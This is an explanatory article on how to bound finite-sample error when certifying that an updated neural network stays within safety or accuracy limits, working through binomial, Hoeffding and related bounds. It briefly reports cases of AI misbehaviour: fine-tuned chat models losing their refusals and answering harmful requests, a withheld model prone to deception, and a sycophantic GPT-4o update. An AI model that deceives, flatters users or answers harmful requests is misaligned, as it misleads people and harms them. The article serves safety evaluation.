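# Finite-sample error in certificates for updated neural networks

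## What a certificate for an updated network says, and where the sample enters

A certificate for an updated neural network guarantees that a measured property, such as accuracy on an old task or the share of harmful requests the network answers, stays within a limit after the update. The guarantee covers all inputs of a certain kind, but nobody can test them all, so the issuer tests a finite sample and generalizes from it. By chance, the sample can contain a smaller share of hard cases than the full set of inputs. Finite-sample error is the gap between the score on the sample and the score over all inputs, and a sound certificate allows for it by guaranteeing less than the tests showed.

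A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. An update is any later change to the parameters. Fine-tuning, the most common kind, continues training on a smaller set of new examples. Continual learning trains the network on new tasks one after another, and quantisation rounds the parameters so that the network can run on cheaper hardware.

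### Why an old test result may not survive an update

New training changes parameters that old behaviour also depends on, and an ordinary training objective doesn't penalise damage to that behaviour. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, and warns that it can affect safety behaviour as well as accuracy. One cause is that a small model that has already learned from a very large dataset may have no spare capacity, so new information overwrites old. Another is a poor fit between the model and the new data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper bound on the forgetting in a single training step. The bound grows with the step size and the square root of the model's current error on the new examples, so it is usually highest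 early in fine-tuning, when the model still fits the new data badly.

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it comply with more harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions, and counted how many harmful requests each version answered. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, complied with 0.7% of 288 harmful requests before fine-tuning. The team then trained it for 200 steps on 1,600 examples using LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. Nine versions trained on general instruction data complied with between 34% and 59% of the same requests, while six versions trained on maths word problems or medical questions complied with between 0.3% and 1.4%. When asked how to rob a bank,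 the original model declined, but a version trained on the instruction dataset Alpaca began its answer with a plan. Across the study, compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

Compliance also varied with the random seed. Three runs of the same recipe on the same model, differing only in seed, varied by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a good test result for one run is weak evidence about the others. The fine-tuned models all retained the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. A simple linear classifier fitted to the original model's internal states at the end of the request still separated the two kinds in every fine-tuned version. A check for this distinction would therefore have passed all 138 models, including those that answered most of the harmful requests.

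Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that fully retesting a network after each update is often impractical, because it is too expensive, takes too long or requires data that the developer can no longer obtain. They also cite US Food and Drug Administration guidelines that allow pre-planned updates only where the maker can show in advance that the updates are safe. A retest also uses a finite sample, so it raises the same statistical question as a certificate.

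### The quantities in the claim

θ denotes the parameters before the update, and θ′ denotes the parameters after it. An example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input and y is the correct answer or label. The specification function φ(θ′, x, y) measures how badly the updated model violates the required property on one example, so lower values are better. The simplest φ takes two values. For accuracy, it is 1 if the model gets the example wrong and 0 otherwise. For refusals, it is 1 if the model complies with a harmful request and 0 otherwise. The average of such a φ is an error rate or a compliance rate.

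Two different averages matter. The empirical risk is the average over the N examples that the issuer actually tested, the certification sample:

R̂(θ′) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(θ′, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The population risk, R(θ′), is the average of φ over the whole distribution P of inputs that the claim is about, each weighted by how often it occurs:

R(θ′) = E[φ(θ′, x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

E stands for this weighted average. The threshold δ is the largest population risk that the certificate allows, so the claim to establish is R(θ′) ≤ δ. This claim concerns only the old property, so a model that learned nothing from its fine-tuning can satisfy it.

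Developers already hold models to limits, though not always numerical ones. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, added that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models. The threshold δ expresses this kind of limit as a number.

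*New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates "benchmark accuracy", the performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", the performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators often report one average without making clear which of the two they mean. Uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because it includes the chance in how the test questions were selected. Some pairs of language models in NIST's data differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In these pairs, one model does better on the test questions, but the evidence does not show that it would do better on others like them.

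### Computation, inference and assumption

Any such certificate combines a computation on the stored examples, a statistical inference from those examples to the population, and an assumption that inputs in actual use resemble that population.

For a single model, the issuer runs the model on the N examples, scores each with φ and averages the scores. Anyone with the same model, examples and scoring rule will get the same number, provided the model gives the same answer each time. Cao and colleagues ensured this by having their models pick the most probable next word at every step. Many chat systems choose words partly at random, so their scores can change between runs on the same questions. NIST's statistical model measures this variation separately from the variation between questions. On two reasoning tasks in the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, the tested models averaged about 83%, but their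 results on any single question were steadier in one task than in the other. When answers are random, the exact result applies to the answers the issuer stored.

Even a rigorous proof about the stored examples cannot make up for a small sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average φ over those examples for every model in a region of parameters, but they warn that such a calculation may be unsound without a correction for sample size. In an extreme case, a region computed from one held-out test point could be very large, while its guarantee would be trivial. They make the same criticism of InterContiNet, an earlier method for certifying continual learning, which does not account for finite-sample error.

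Inference from the sample to the population requires the examples to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that the issuer draws each one separately from the same fixed distribution P. Two hundred rewordings of ten questions are not independent, and they carry much less information than 200 independent examples would. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that the condition also rules out choosing examples by a rule of thumb, such as picking the hard cases or the typical ones. The examples must also be held out, meaning that they played no part in the fine-tuning, unless the issuer uses a method built for reused data.

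The deployment assumption is that users will send the model inputs distributed like P. The certification sample cannot confirm this, since every example in it came from P. OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter and agree with users too readily. Before the launch, the company's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

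A deployed system can also come to differ from the tested one while its parameters stay fixed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints about worsening answers to three changes outside the model: a different default for reasoning effort, a caching change that dropped earlier reasoning, and a new instruction meant to shorten answers. The changes affected the coding tool Claude Code and two related products, but not the API. None of them is an update in the sense used here, so a certificate computed from the parameters alone would have remained valid while some users got worse answers.

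### Six errors in 200

Suppose a firm fine-tunes a classifier that flags abusive messages. It wants to certify that the classifier gets at most 5% of messages wrong, so δ = 5%. It draws 200 held-out messages at random, runs the classifier on them and finds 6 errors.

The empirical risk on these 200 messages is exactly 6/200 = 3%, so it needs no margin of error. The population risk is still unknown. The 6 errors and 194 correct answers rule out only 0% and 100%. Every value in between is possible, though many are very unlikely.

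How unlikely this is depends on how much the error rate varies between samples of 200 messages. If the population risk really is 3% and the firm repeats its test many times, with 200 fresh messages each time, then each message has a 3% chance of being an error, independently of the others. The number of errors per test therefore follows the binomial distribution. Exactly 6 errors would occur in only 16% of the tests. In 94% of them, the count would be between 2 and 10, an observed error rate of 1% to 5%, even though the classifier never changed. With 2,000 messages per test, the variation would be roughly a third as large, and the corresponding range would be about 2.3% to 3.7%.

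A classifier with a population risk just above 5% does not meet the firm's threshold, but because of this scatter it would still make 6 errors or fewer in about 12% of tests. An observed error rate of 3% therefore doesn't prove that the population risk is under 5%.

In the Llama example, compliance rose from 2 requests out of 288 to between 98 and 170, far more than chance in the choice of requests could plausibly produce. For the six versions that kept refusing, the figures of 0.3% and 1.4% represent 1 request and 4 requests. Whether a version met a certificate's limit of 1% compliance would therefore depend on a difference of only a few requests.

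### What "with probability 95%" refers to

Certificates usually carry a phrase such as "with probability at least 95%". The remaining 5% is the failure probability β, which means that the procedure has at most a 5% chance, over the random draw of the sample, of giving a false guarantee. The limit that the issuer computes varies with the sample, while the population risk is fixed but unknown.

The 95% describes the reliability of the method before the firm draws its 200 messages. It is not the chance that this particular certificate is true, because after the draw nothing random is left and the stated limit is either true or false. The share of false certificates among all those that issuers publish is a different quantity, and it can be higher than β.

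To achieve a given β, the issuer needs to add a margin to the empirical risk before stating the limit. Without a margin, the procedure fails nearly half the time, because the empirical risk falls below the population risk about as often as above it. The table gives the binomial probabilities for samples of 200, first with the observed rate as the stated limit, then with 2.5 percentage points added, a margin chosen arbitrarily for illustration.

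| True population risk | Chance of a false limit, no margin | Chance of a false limit, 2.5 points added |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 44% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 45% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 47% | 9.3% |

A margin of 2.5 points easily achieves the promised 95% confidence if the population risk is 3%, but not if it is 10%. Because the issuer does not know the population risk, a valid margin has to keep the failure probability at or below β for every value the risk could take. For samples of 200, a fixed margin of 2.5 points is too small to do that. Yet even this margin raises the firm's observed risk of 3% to 5.5%, above the 5% threshold, so the firm cannot certify the classifier on the basis of six errors in 200.

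## Deciding exactly what is to be guaranteed

The firm with six errors in 200 needed a claim about only one classifier and one population of messages. Other certificates cover every model that a fine-tuning service might produce, or only the score on a stored list of questions. The issuer has to choose the claim before drawing the sample, because the failure probability β describes a procedure fixed in advance. Choosing the claim after seeing the results is a different procedure, usually with a higher chance of a false guarantee.

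### One model, a procedure, a region or a mechanism

| Object | Claim | Does it cover a rerun with a new random seed? |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen checkpoint θ′ | R(θ′) ≤ δ | No |
| A training procedure | The average of R(θ′) over its runs is at most δ | Only on average |
| A region T of parameter space | R(θ′) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T | If the new model lies in T |
| An update mechanism M | R(θ + M(θ, D′)) ≤ δ for every dataset D′ | Yes, if M produced the new model |

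A company that deploys one model needs a claim only about that checkpoint (the saved copy of its parameters), and a held-out sample is enough to test it. A company selling a fine-tuning recipe may want a claim about the recipe itself, which is much harder to test. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) proves how much harder for testers who can run a training procedure as often as they like but cannot analyse its internals. The paper considers risk averaged over random training sets and seeds.

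Suppose such a tester has k times as much data as one training run uses, and accepts at most a chance β of passing a procedure whose average risk is δ or more. If φ is 0 or 1 and the worst possible model fails on every input, the chance of passing a good procedure with average risk r is at most about

β × (1 + (δ − r)/(1 − δ))ᵏ

With β and δ both at 5%, a procedure that never makes an error has a 5.3% chance of passing when k is 1 and an 8% chance when k is 10. The chance approaches 100% only when k is about 58. For a recipe that trains on 1,600 examples, that means more than 90,000 examples in total. A simple test comes close to this limit. It splits the data into separate batches, trains a model on each, and tries each model on one fresh example. Luo and Barber also show that it doesn't help to assume the procedure is stable, meaning that changing one training example has little effect,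 unless the stability is so strong that all runs have nearly the same risk.

The shortage of data disappears if the training set is fixed and only the seed varies, since the issuer can then use more computing time to produce more runs. But an average over runs is a poor guide to any single run, as the differences between seeds in the study by Cao and colleagues showed.

A claim about a region covers every model in some part of parameter space, regardless of how training reached that model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call a connected region T around the current parameters θ a locally invariant domain (LID) if R(θ′) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T. A region containing only θ is an LID whenever R(θ) ≤ δ, so a useful LID must be large enough to leave room for learning.

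Their definition of a δ-safe update mechanism covers the method that makes the updates. A mechanism M takes the current parameters θ and a new dataset D′, and returns a change to the parameters. It is δ-safe if

for every D′: E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ, with (x, y) drawn from P

This means that for every dataset anyone might supply, the updated model's average violation over the old task's inputs is at most δ. The bound must hold for each dataset separately, including any that an attacker has designed to do damage, so good results on a thousand datasets cannot make up for a bad result on one. The starting model, the property φ, the population P and the threshold are all fixed before anyone supplies the dataset D′.

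The starting model must therefore meet the threshold itself if an empty dataset leaves it unchanged. The guarantee again does not cover performance on the new task, since nobody could promise that on a dataset chosen by an adversary. A LID gives a simple way to build a safe mechanism, which runs any training method and, if the resulting model falls outside T, moves it to the nearest model inside.

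The definition contains no failure probability because it refers to the true population risk. When the issuer estimates that risk from a sample, the guarantee needs a failure probability β, and where β appears in the sentence changes what is guaranteed. "For each update, with probability 95%, the risk is at most δ" allows the bound to fail for different updates on different samples. With 20 possible updates, the chance that it fails for at least one could be as high as 100%. "With probability 95%, the risk is at most δ for every update" limits that chance to 5%. Customers who choose their own updates after the certificate is issued need the second wording.

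### A pool of prompts or the population behind it

Suppose a company stores 10,000 harmful prompts and wants to certify that its updated chatbot answers at most 3% of harmful requests. It draws 1,000 of the prompts at random, and the chatbot answers 20. This result supports a claim about the 10,000 prompts, since each was equally likely to be drawn. If the company then tests all 10,000 and the chatbot answers 200, the rate for the pool is exactly 2% and needs no margin for sampling error.

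But users write their own prompts. If one harmful request in ten comes in a language missing from the pool, and the chatbot answers 40% of those and 2% of the rest, the population risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%, almost twice the limit. The company would not discover this by sampling from the pool, however many prompts it drew.

A pool supports a claim about the population if the company collected it by independent draws from that population, but the pool's size still limits the precision. With a pool of 10,000 prompts and a rate near 2%, the standard deviation of the estimate after 5,000 prompts is 0.14 percentage points for the pool and 0.20 for the population. After all 10,000 prompts, it is zero for the pool and 0.14 for the population. Drawing 50,000 times from the pool with replacement would not bring the population figure below 0.14, although a calculation with N = 50,000 would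 wrongly give 0.06.

The usual formula for the standard error divides the standard deviation of the scores on N questions by √N. This is valid if the guarantee covers the population the questions were drawn from. If it covers only a fixed set of questions, the formula overestimates the error, as NIST showed with results from the science test GPQA-Diamond. Asking each question several times reduces the error from randomness in the answers, but not the error from the choice of questions.

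### A guarantee for most samples or on average over samples

Issuers often use the sample to choose what they deploy. A company might, for example, use its test results to decide how strict to make a chatbot's safety filter. A different sample S would then lead to a different system θ′(S) with a different population risk. A high-probability guarantee limits how often that risk exceeds the threshold:

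Pr[R(θ′(S)) ≤ δ] ≥ 1 − β

A conformal guarantee, named after a family of statistical methods called conformal prediction, usually limits the average risk over all the samples that the company might have drawn:

E[R(θ′(S))] ≤ δ

Suppose δ is 5%, and 90% of samples lead to a filter that lets through 2% of harmful answers. The other 10% contain few hard cases and lead to a filter that lets through 30%. The average risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, so the average guarantee holds. Yet one in ten companies that follow this procedure will deploy a chatbot with six times the permitted risk, and may not be able to tell from their own sample. A high-probability guarantee with β = 5% would not hold, because 10% of samples lead to a filter whose risk exceeds δ.

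A system can also meet the high-probability guarantee but not the average one. If 96% of samples lead to a risk of 4.9% and the other 4% lead to a system that always fails, the high-probability guarantee holds but the average risk is 8.7%. An average guarantee does limit how often the risk can be high. If the average is 5%, at most one sample in ten can lead to a risk of 50% or more. This argument gives only a weak high-probability guarantee, though, because the company would need an average of 0.25% to conclude that the risk is at most 5% with probability 95%.

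*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an average guarantee to decide how far an updated model may depart from an older one. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation, so a language model is a policy whose actions are answers. The method starts with an old policy whose risk is already within the threshold and a new policy that performs better but may be unsafe. For each answer, the method divides the new policy's probability by the old policy's and caps this ratio at a number c. The resulting combined policy stays close to the old one when c is small and can act like the new one when c is large.

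To choose c, the method reuses answers that the old policy has already given. It gives more weight to answers that the combined policy would produce more often, and adds a worst-case violation to stand for the next, unseen answer. It then raises c step by step and stops before the weighted average violation exceeds δ. If φ lies between 0 and 1 and δ is at most 50%, the resulting average risk is at most

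δ + (1 − δ) × s

where s measures how much the chosen c changes, in relative terms, when one calibration example is replaced by another. With δ = 5% and s = 0.01, the guarantee is 5.95%. The theorem assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments use approximations. It also assumes that the old policy is safe, which is itself a claim about population risk that someone has to establish.

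In one experiment, a 14-million-parameter language model proposed sequences in a simulated molecular design task, and the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned it on the results. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. The method kept the violation rate under control while the proposals continued to improve.

Prinster and colleagues contrast their approach with Seldonian algorithms, which return a model only if a test shows, with high probability, that it meets the user's limits. High-probability bounds protect better against a bad outcome, but they are more cautious. When the team filtered false statements out of medical answers, a related conformal method kept the share of false statements at or below the target and retained more of the true ones than Learn Then Test, a method with a high-probability guarantee. A Seldonian algorithm can certify the model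 it returns, whereas the team's cap on probability ratios can make a third party's unsafe model usable by keeping it closer to a safe one.

A hospital installing one system has good reason to want a high-probability guarantee, since it gets only one draw of the sample. A guarantee on the average may suit an organisation that calibrates hundreds of systems on separate samples and cares about the total number of errors. Neither guarantee protects every group of users, because the risk R is itself an average over inputs. A risk of 5% can mean no errors for nine users in ten and errors half the time for the tenth.

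### Proofs about the change in weights

Some certificates for updated models require no test of behaviour. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) consider a company that fine-tunes a trusted model and wants to keep the new weights secret, while a regulator wants to know that the change was limited. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment, which ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the weights satisfy a condition and reveals nothing else about them.

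The condition can take three forms. A norm bound limits the overall size of the change, and a sparsity bound limits how many parameters changed. A rank bound requires the change to each weight matrix to be a sum of a few simple patterns, as in LoRA fine-tuning. The verifier checks the condition with random challenges. To check sparsity, for example, it compares randomly weighted sums of the actual change and the declared change, which almost certainly differ if the company altered an undeclared parameter. The small chance of error comes from these challenges, so it does not depend on β or the number of test prompts.

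For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the proof took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. In 500 trials of each kind of violation, the prototype rejected every update that broke the rank or sparsity limit, and 498 of the 500 updates whose norm was 1.5 times the limit. The norm result is hard to reconcile with the published threshold. With the stated 40 random checks and a 0.5% failure probability, the threshold is about 4.4 times the norm limit, and a normal approximation suggests such updates would exceed it in only about 13% of trials.

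Even a perfect proof of this kind doesn't establish how the updated model will behave. The Llama versions that began to answer many harmful requests were LoRA updates, so one could have proved that their changes had the declared rank. A norm bound limits how far the outputs can move if their sensitivity to the parameters is known, but Shang and colleagues warn that this limit can be very loose. It also covers only the change from the original model, whose population risk must still be estimated from a sample.

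A proof about weights is more useful with a certified region. If every change within the norm bound stays inside a LID, the proof shows that the secret model is in the LID too. The LID's certificate then bounds the model's behaviour, with the same β.

### Certified unlearning

Machine unlearning is the removal of the influence of particular training examples, for instance when a person asks a company to delete their data. Retraining without those examples would do it, but at great cost. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, instead fine-tune the existing model on the remaining data and add random noise to the parameters at every step. Their certificate compares the result with a reference model, which never saw the deleted examples and went through the same noisy fine-tuning. For any set O of possible parameter values,

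Pr[unlearned model in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference model in O] + η

and the same holds with the two models swapped. Small values of ε and η make the two hard to tell apart. The paper writes δ for η, which has nothing to do with the threshold δ used here.

The probabilities in this formula come from the added noise. In the simplest version of the method, the noise needs a variance of

σ² = 9 ln(1/η) × (C₀ + C₁γK)² / (ε²K)

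where K is the number of steps, γ is the step size, and C₀ and C₁ are caps on the size of the starting parameters and of each gradient, the direction in which a training step moves them. Halving ε quadruples the variance. The formula contains no N and no φ, and the proof makes no assumption about the loss function used in training.

So the model can become useless while its certificate remains valid. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied this method to an image classifier. Its accuracy on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%, and another 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. They write that the guarantee "certifies indistinguishability, but not high utility". They reduced the damage by adding noise to one block of parameters at a time. They also replaced a worst-case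 assumption about the distance between the original and retrained models with an estimate, so the certificate in their experiments depends on that estimate.

The comparison with a reference model gives some information about behaviour, because O can be the set of models whose population risk exceeds the threshold. If the reference model is in that set with probability 1% and ε is 1, the unlearned model is in it with probability at most about 2.7% plus η. But the unlearning certificate doesn't include the 1% figure, which has to be estimated by producing reference models and testing them on examples from P.

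## Computing how much the sample can mislead

Several formulas give the issuer a margin that is valid whatever the true population risk is. They rely on different assumptions about the scores, and on the same 200 examples the largest valid margin can be more than five times the smallest.

The bounds below apply to one model θ′, fixed before the issuer draws N i.i.d. examples. If θ′ was tuned on the same examples, the issuer needs other tools, such as PAC-Bayes bounds.

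### Bounds from the variance and from the range

Chebyshev's inequality uses the variance σ² of the scores, which is the average squared distance between φ and its mean. Averaging N independent scores reduces the variance to σ²/N. If the empirical risk missed the population risk by ε or more with a probability above σ²/(Nε²), those misses alone would push the variance above σ²/N, which is a contradiction. Setting the probability to β and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − β,

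R(θ′) ≤ R̂(θ′) + √(σ²/(Nβ))

The issuer rarely knows σ², but a score between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1/4. With 200 examples and β = 5%, this worst case gives a margin of 15.8 percentage points. Using the sample's variance instead would not be valid, because a sample that happens to lack hard cases will also have too little variance.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores. If φ always lies between a and b, then with probability at least 1 − β

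R(θ′) ≤ R̂(θ′) + (b − a) √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

For 200 examples scored between 0 and 1, the margin is 8.7 points. The proof rests on a fact about such scores: for any number λ, the quantity exp(λ(R − φ) − λ²/8) has an average of at most 1. Because the examples are independent, the product of these quantities over the whole sample also averages at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 1/β with probability at most β. So, with probability at least 1 − β, the product stays below 1/β, and taking logarithms gives

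R − R̂ ≤ ln(1/β)/(Nλ) + λ/8

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(8 ln(1/β)/N), and there it equals Hoeffding's margin.

Lowering β widens Chebyshev's margin much more than Hoeffding's. With 1,000 examples, lowering it from 5% to 0.1% raises Hoeffding's margin from 3.9 to 5.9 points and Chebyshev's from 7.1 to 50 points. At β = 5%, Chebyshev gives the smaller margin only if the issuer knows from another source that the standard deviation σ is below about 0.27.

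### Counting errors exactly

When φ is 0 or 1, the number of errors follows the binomial distribution, so the issuer can compute its probabilities directly. The Clopper-Pearson bound, named after the statisticians who published it in 1934, is the error rate R_U at which K or fewer errors in N examples would have probability exactly β:

Σ (from k = 0 to K) C(N, k) R_Uᵏ (1 − R_U)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = β

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of N. The bound fails only if the error count in the test is so low that, at the true error rate, a count that low or lower has a probability below β. That happens in at most a fraction β of tests, whatever the true rate is.

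For 6 errors in 200, R_U is 5.8%, compared with 11.7% for Hoeffding's bound and 18.8% for Chebyshev's. The firm with the abusive-message classifier still can't certify its 5% limit, but it misses by only 0.8 percentage points. To pass with 200 messages, the classifier can make at most 4 errors, and one with a true error rate of 3% would do so in only 28% of tests. With 1,000 messages, the same classifier would pass about 94% of the time. The firm has to choose the number of messages in advance, because adding more until the classifier passes raises the failure probability unless the firm uses an anytime-valid test, which allows for repeated looks.

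Statistical software usually returns a two-sided interval, which assigns half of β to a lower limit that a certificate doesn't need. For 6 errors in 200, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 6.4%.

### Graded scores

A specification function can also be graded, for example a harmfulness rating between 0 and 1. The binomial formula no longer applies, and Hoeffding's margin stays the same even if nearly all the ratings are close together. Bennett's inequality does better with a small variance. Its margin is

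√(2σ² ln(1/β)/N) + ln(1/β)/(3N)

but σ² is again unknown. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced it with the sample variance V, at a price. In the notation used here (they write δ for the failure probability), the margin becomes

√(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Their proof allots half of β to Bennett's inequality and half to a second bound, under which the true standard deviation exceeds the sample's by at most √(2 ln(2/β)/(N − 1)). Substituting the second bound into the first produces the correction term. The 7/3 in that term is the sum of 2, from the uncertainty in the standard deviation, and 1/3, from the last term of Bennett's inequality.

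If 5,000 ratings have a standard deviation of 0.05, this margin is 0.36 points, compared with 1.7 points from Hoeffding's inequality. With 200 examples, the correction term alone is 4.3 points, so the method is useful mainly for samples in the thousands.

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) derives tighter bounds from an imaginary betting game. For each candidate value m of the population risk, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the scores will average less than m. An example with score φ multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(m − φ), where λ is the size of the bet. The gambler can choose a new λ before each example, using only the earlier examples, provided that the capital can never become negative. If the risk really is m, the game is fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/β is at most β. The issuer can therefore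 rule out any m for which the capital reaches 1/β.

With β = 5%, the gambler needs to reach a capital of 20. Suppose the firm expects about 3% errors and fixes its bets accordingly. Against m = 7%, each correct answer multiplies the capital by 0.97/0.93, or 1.043, and each error multiplies it by 0.03/0.07, or 0.43. After 194 correct answers and 6 errors the capital is 21.9, which rules out 7%. Against m = 5% it is only 2.7, so 5% remains possible. Repeating the game for every m gives an upper bound of 6.9%.

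That is worse than the exact binomial bound, which is hard to improve on for a fixed number of right-or-wrong answers. But the game works just as well with graded scores. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, betting intervals were generally narrower than Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals, especially when the scores varied little and clustered near one end of the range. The method also extends to drawing without replacement from a fixed list, such as a company's pool of stored prompts.

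### The normal approximation

Most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. The resulting upper limit is

R̂(θ′) + z σ̂/√N

where σ̂ is the sample standard deviation and z is 1.645 for β = 5%. Student's t distribution replaces z with a slightly larger number, 1.653 for 200 examples, to allow for the error in σ̂. The t version is exact if the individual scores are normally distributed, but scores of 0 and 1 are not.

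For the firm's 6 errors in 200, the normal formula gives an upper limit of 4.99% and the t formula gives 4.998%. Either would let the firm certify its classifier, but the exact bound would not. A classifier with a true error rate just over the 5% limit makes 6 or fewer errors in about 12% of such tests, so both formulas fail at more than twice their nominal rate.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and computed intervals by several methods. With 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers,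 also fell short of 95%. When questions came in groups of related items, even a version of the normal formula designed for groups produced intervals that missed the true value too often in small tests.

On a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, some of the normal intervals extended beyond 0% or 100%. Others had no width, because a model that gets every question right or every question wrong has a sample variance of zero.

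Coverage averaged over all accuracies understates the problem for certificates, which usually concern low error rates. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 1% and the issuer tests it on 100 examples. The model makes no errors in 37% of such tests, and the normal formula then gives an upper limit of 0%, so the failure probability is 37%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval still uses a normal approximation, but computes the variance from each candidate error rate instead of from the sample. A Bayesian interval starts by treating all error rates as equally likely. For 6 errors in 200, the one-sided upper limits are 5.7% and 5.8%, respectively, so neither would let the firm certify. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide for ordinary use, but the extra width is useful in a certificate because it keeps the failure probability at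 or below β for every possible error rate. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals come close to β only on average or for most rates.

### Which bound to use

The table gives margins in percentage points at β = 5%. The last three columns assume that the model got 3% of the examples wrong.

| N | Chebyshev, worst-case variance | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Exact binomial | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
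| 200 | 15.8 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5,000 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 15,000 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

For right-or-wrong scores, the exact binomial bound is the natural choice because it assumes nothing beyond i.i.d. examples and any statistics package can compute it. For graded scores between known limits, a betting bound is usually tightest, while empirical Bernstein is simpler and has a closed formula. Hoeffding's margin is larger, but it doesn't depend on the results, so an issuer can calculate it before collecting any data. Chebyshev is a fallback for scores with a known variance but no known range. The normal approximation is adequate for a quick estimate when a test has produced dozens of errors, but it doesn't support a strict guarantee.

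The issuer should choose the bound before seeing the scores. Someone who computes three bounds, each with β = 5%, and reports the lowest could be wrong up to 15% of the time. Splitting β among the three avoids this.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Chebyshev's and Hoeffding's inequalities in their certificates, and ran experiments with stores of 1,000, 5,000 and 15,000 old examples. They subtract the margin from the threshold, so a model passes if

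R̂(θ′) ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

For a threshold of 5%, this requires a measured error rate of at most 1.1% with 1,000 examples and 4.0% with 15,000.

### How many examples a given margin needs

Solving Hoeffding's formula for N gives the number of examples needed for a margin of ε:

N ≥ ln(1/β)/(2ε²)

At β = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 examples for a margin of one percentage point and about 1.5 million for a tenth of a point. Chebyshev's inequality with worst-case variance requires 50,000 and 5 million. With either bound, making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many examples. Tightening β from 5% to 1% under Hoeffding raises the number of examples by only about half.

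These figures allow for an error rate near 50%, where results vary most. With an observed error rate of 3%, the exact binomial bound gives a one-point margin with about 1,100 examples. An issuer who expects a low error rate can plan for far fewer examples by using that bound.

How small the margin must be also depends on the distance between the expected risk and the threshold. If the measured rate is 3% and the threshold is 5%, the margin can be at most two percentage points. The firm would need about 3,750 messages to get a margin that small with Hoeffding's bound, but fewer than 400 with the exact bound, since 12 errors in 400 give an upper limit of 4.8%.

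### Rare failures and severe ones

Some failures have to be so rare that a good model should show none in testing. If the true rate is R, a model passes N independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − R)ᴺ. Setting this equal to β and solving for R gives the exact binomial bound for zero errors:

R_U = 1 − β^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/β)/N

For β = 5%, ln(1/β) is almost exactly 3, which gives the "rule of three": no failures in N tests supports a claim that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. With no failures, 200 tests support a limit of 1.5%, and 3,000 tests support a limit of 0.1%.

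Certifying a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. Hoeffding's inequality is impractical here, since a margin of one in a million would take 1.5 trillion tests. The normal approximation errs in the opposite direction, giving a margin of zero after any run without failures, however short.

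A good model may fail to pass even with three million tests. If its true failure rate is one in two million, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing them without a failure. A developer who wants to pass reliably needs either a model with a failure rate well below the limit or a larger test that allows a few failures.

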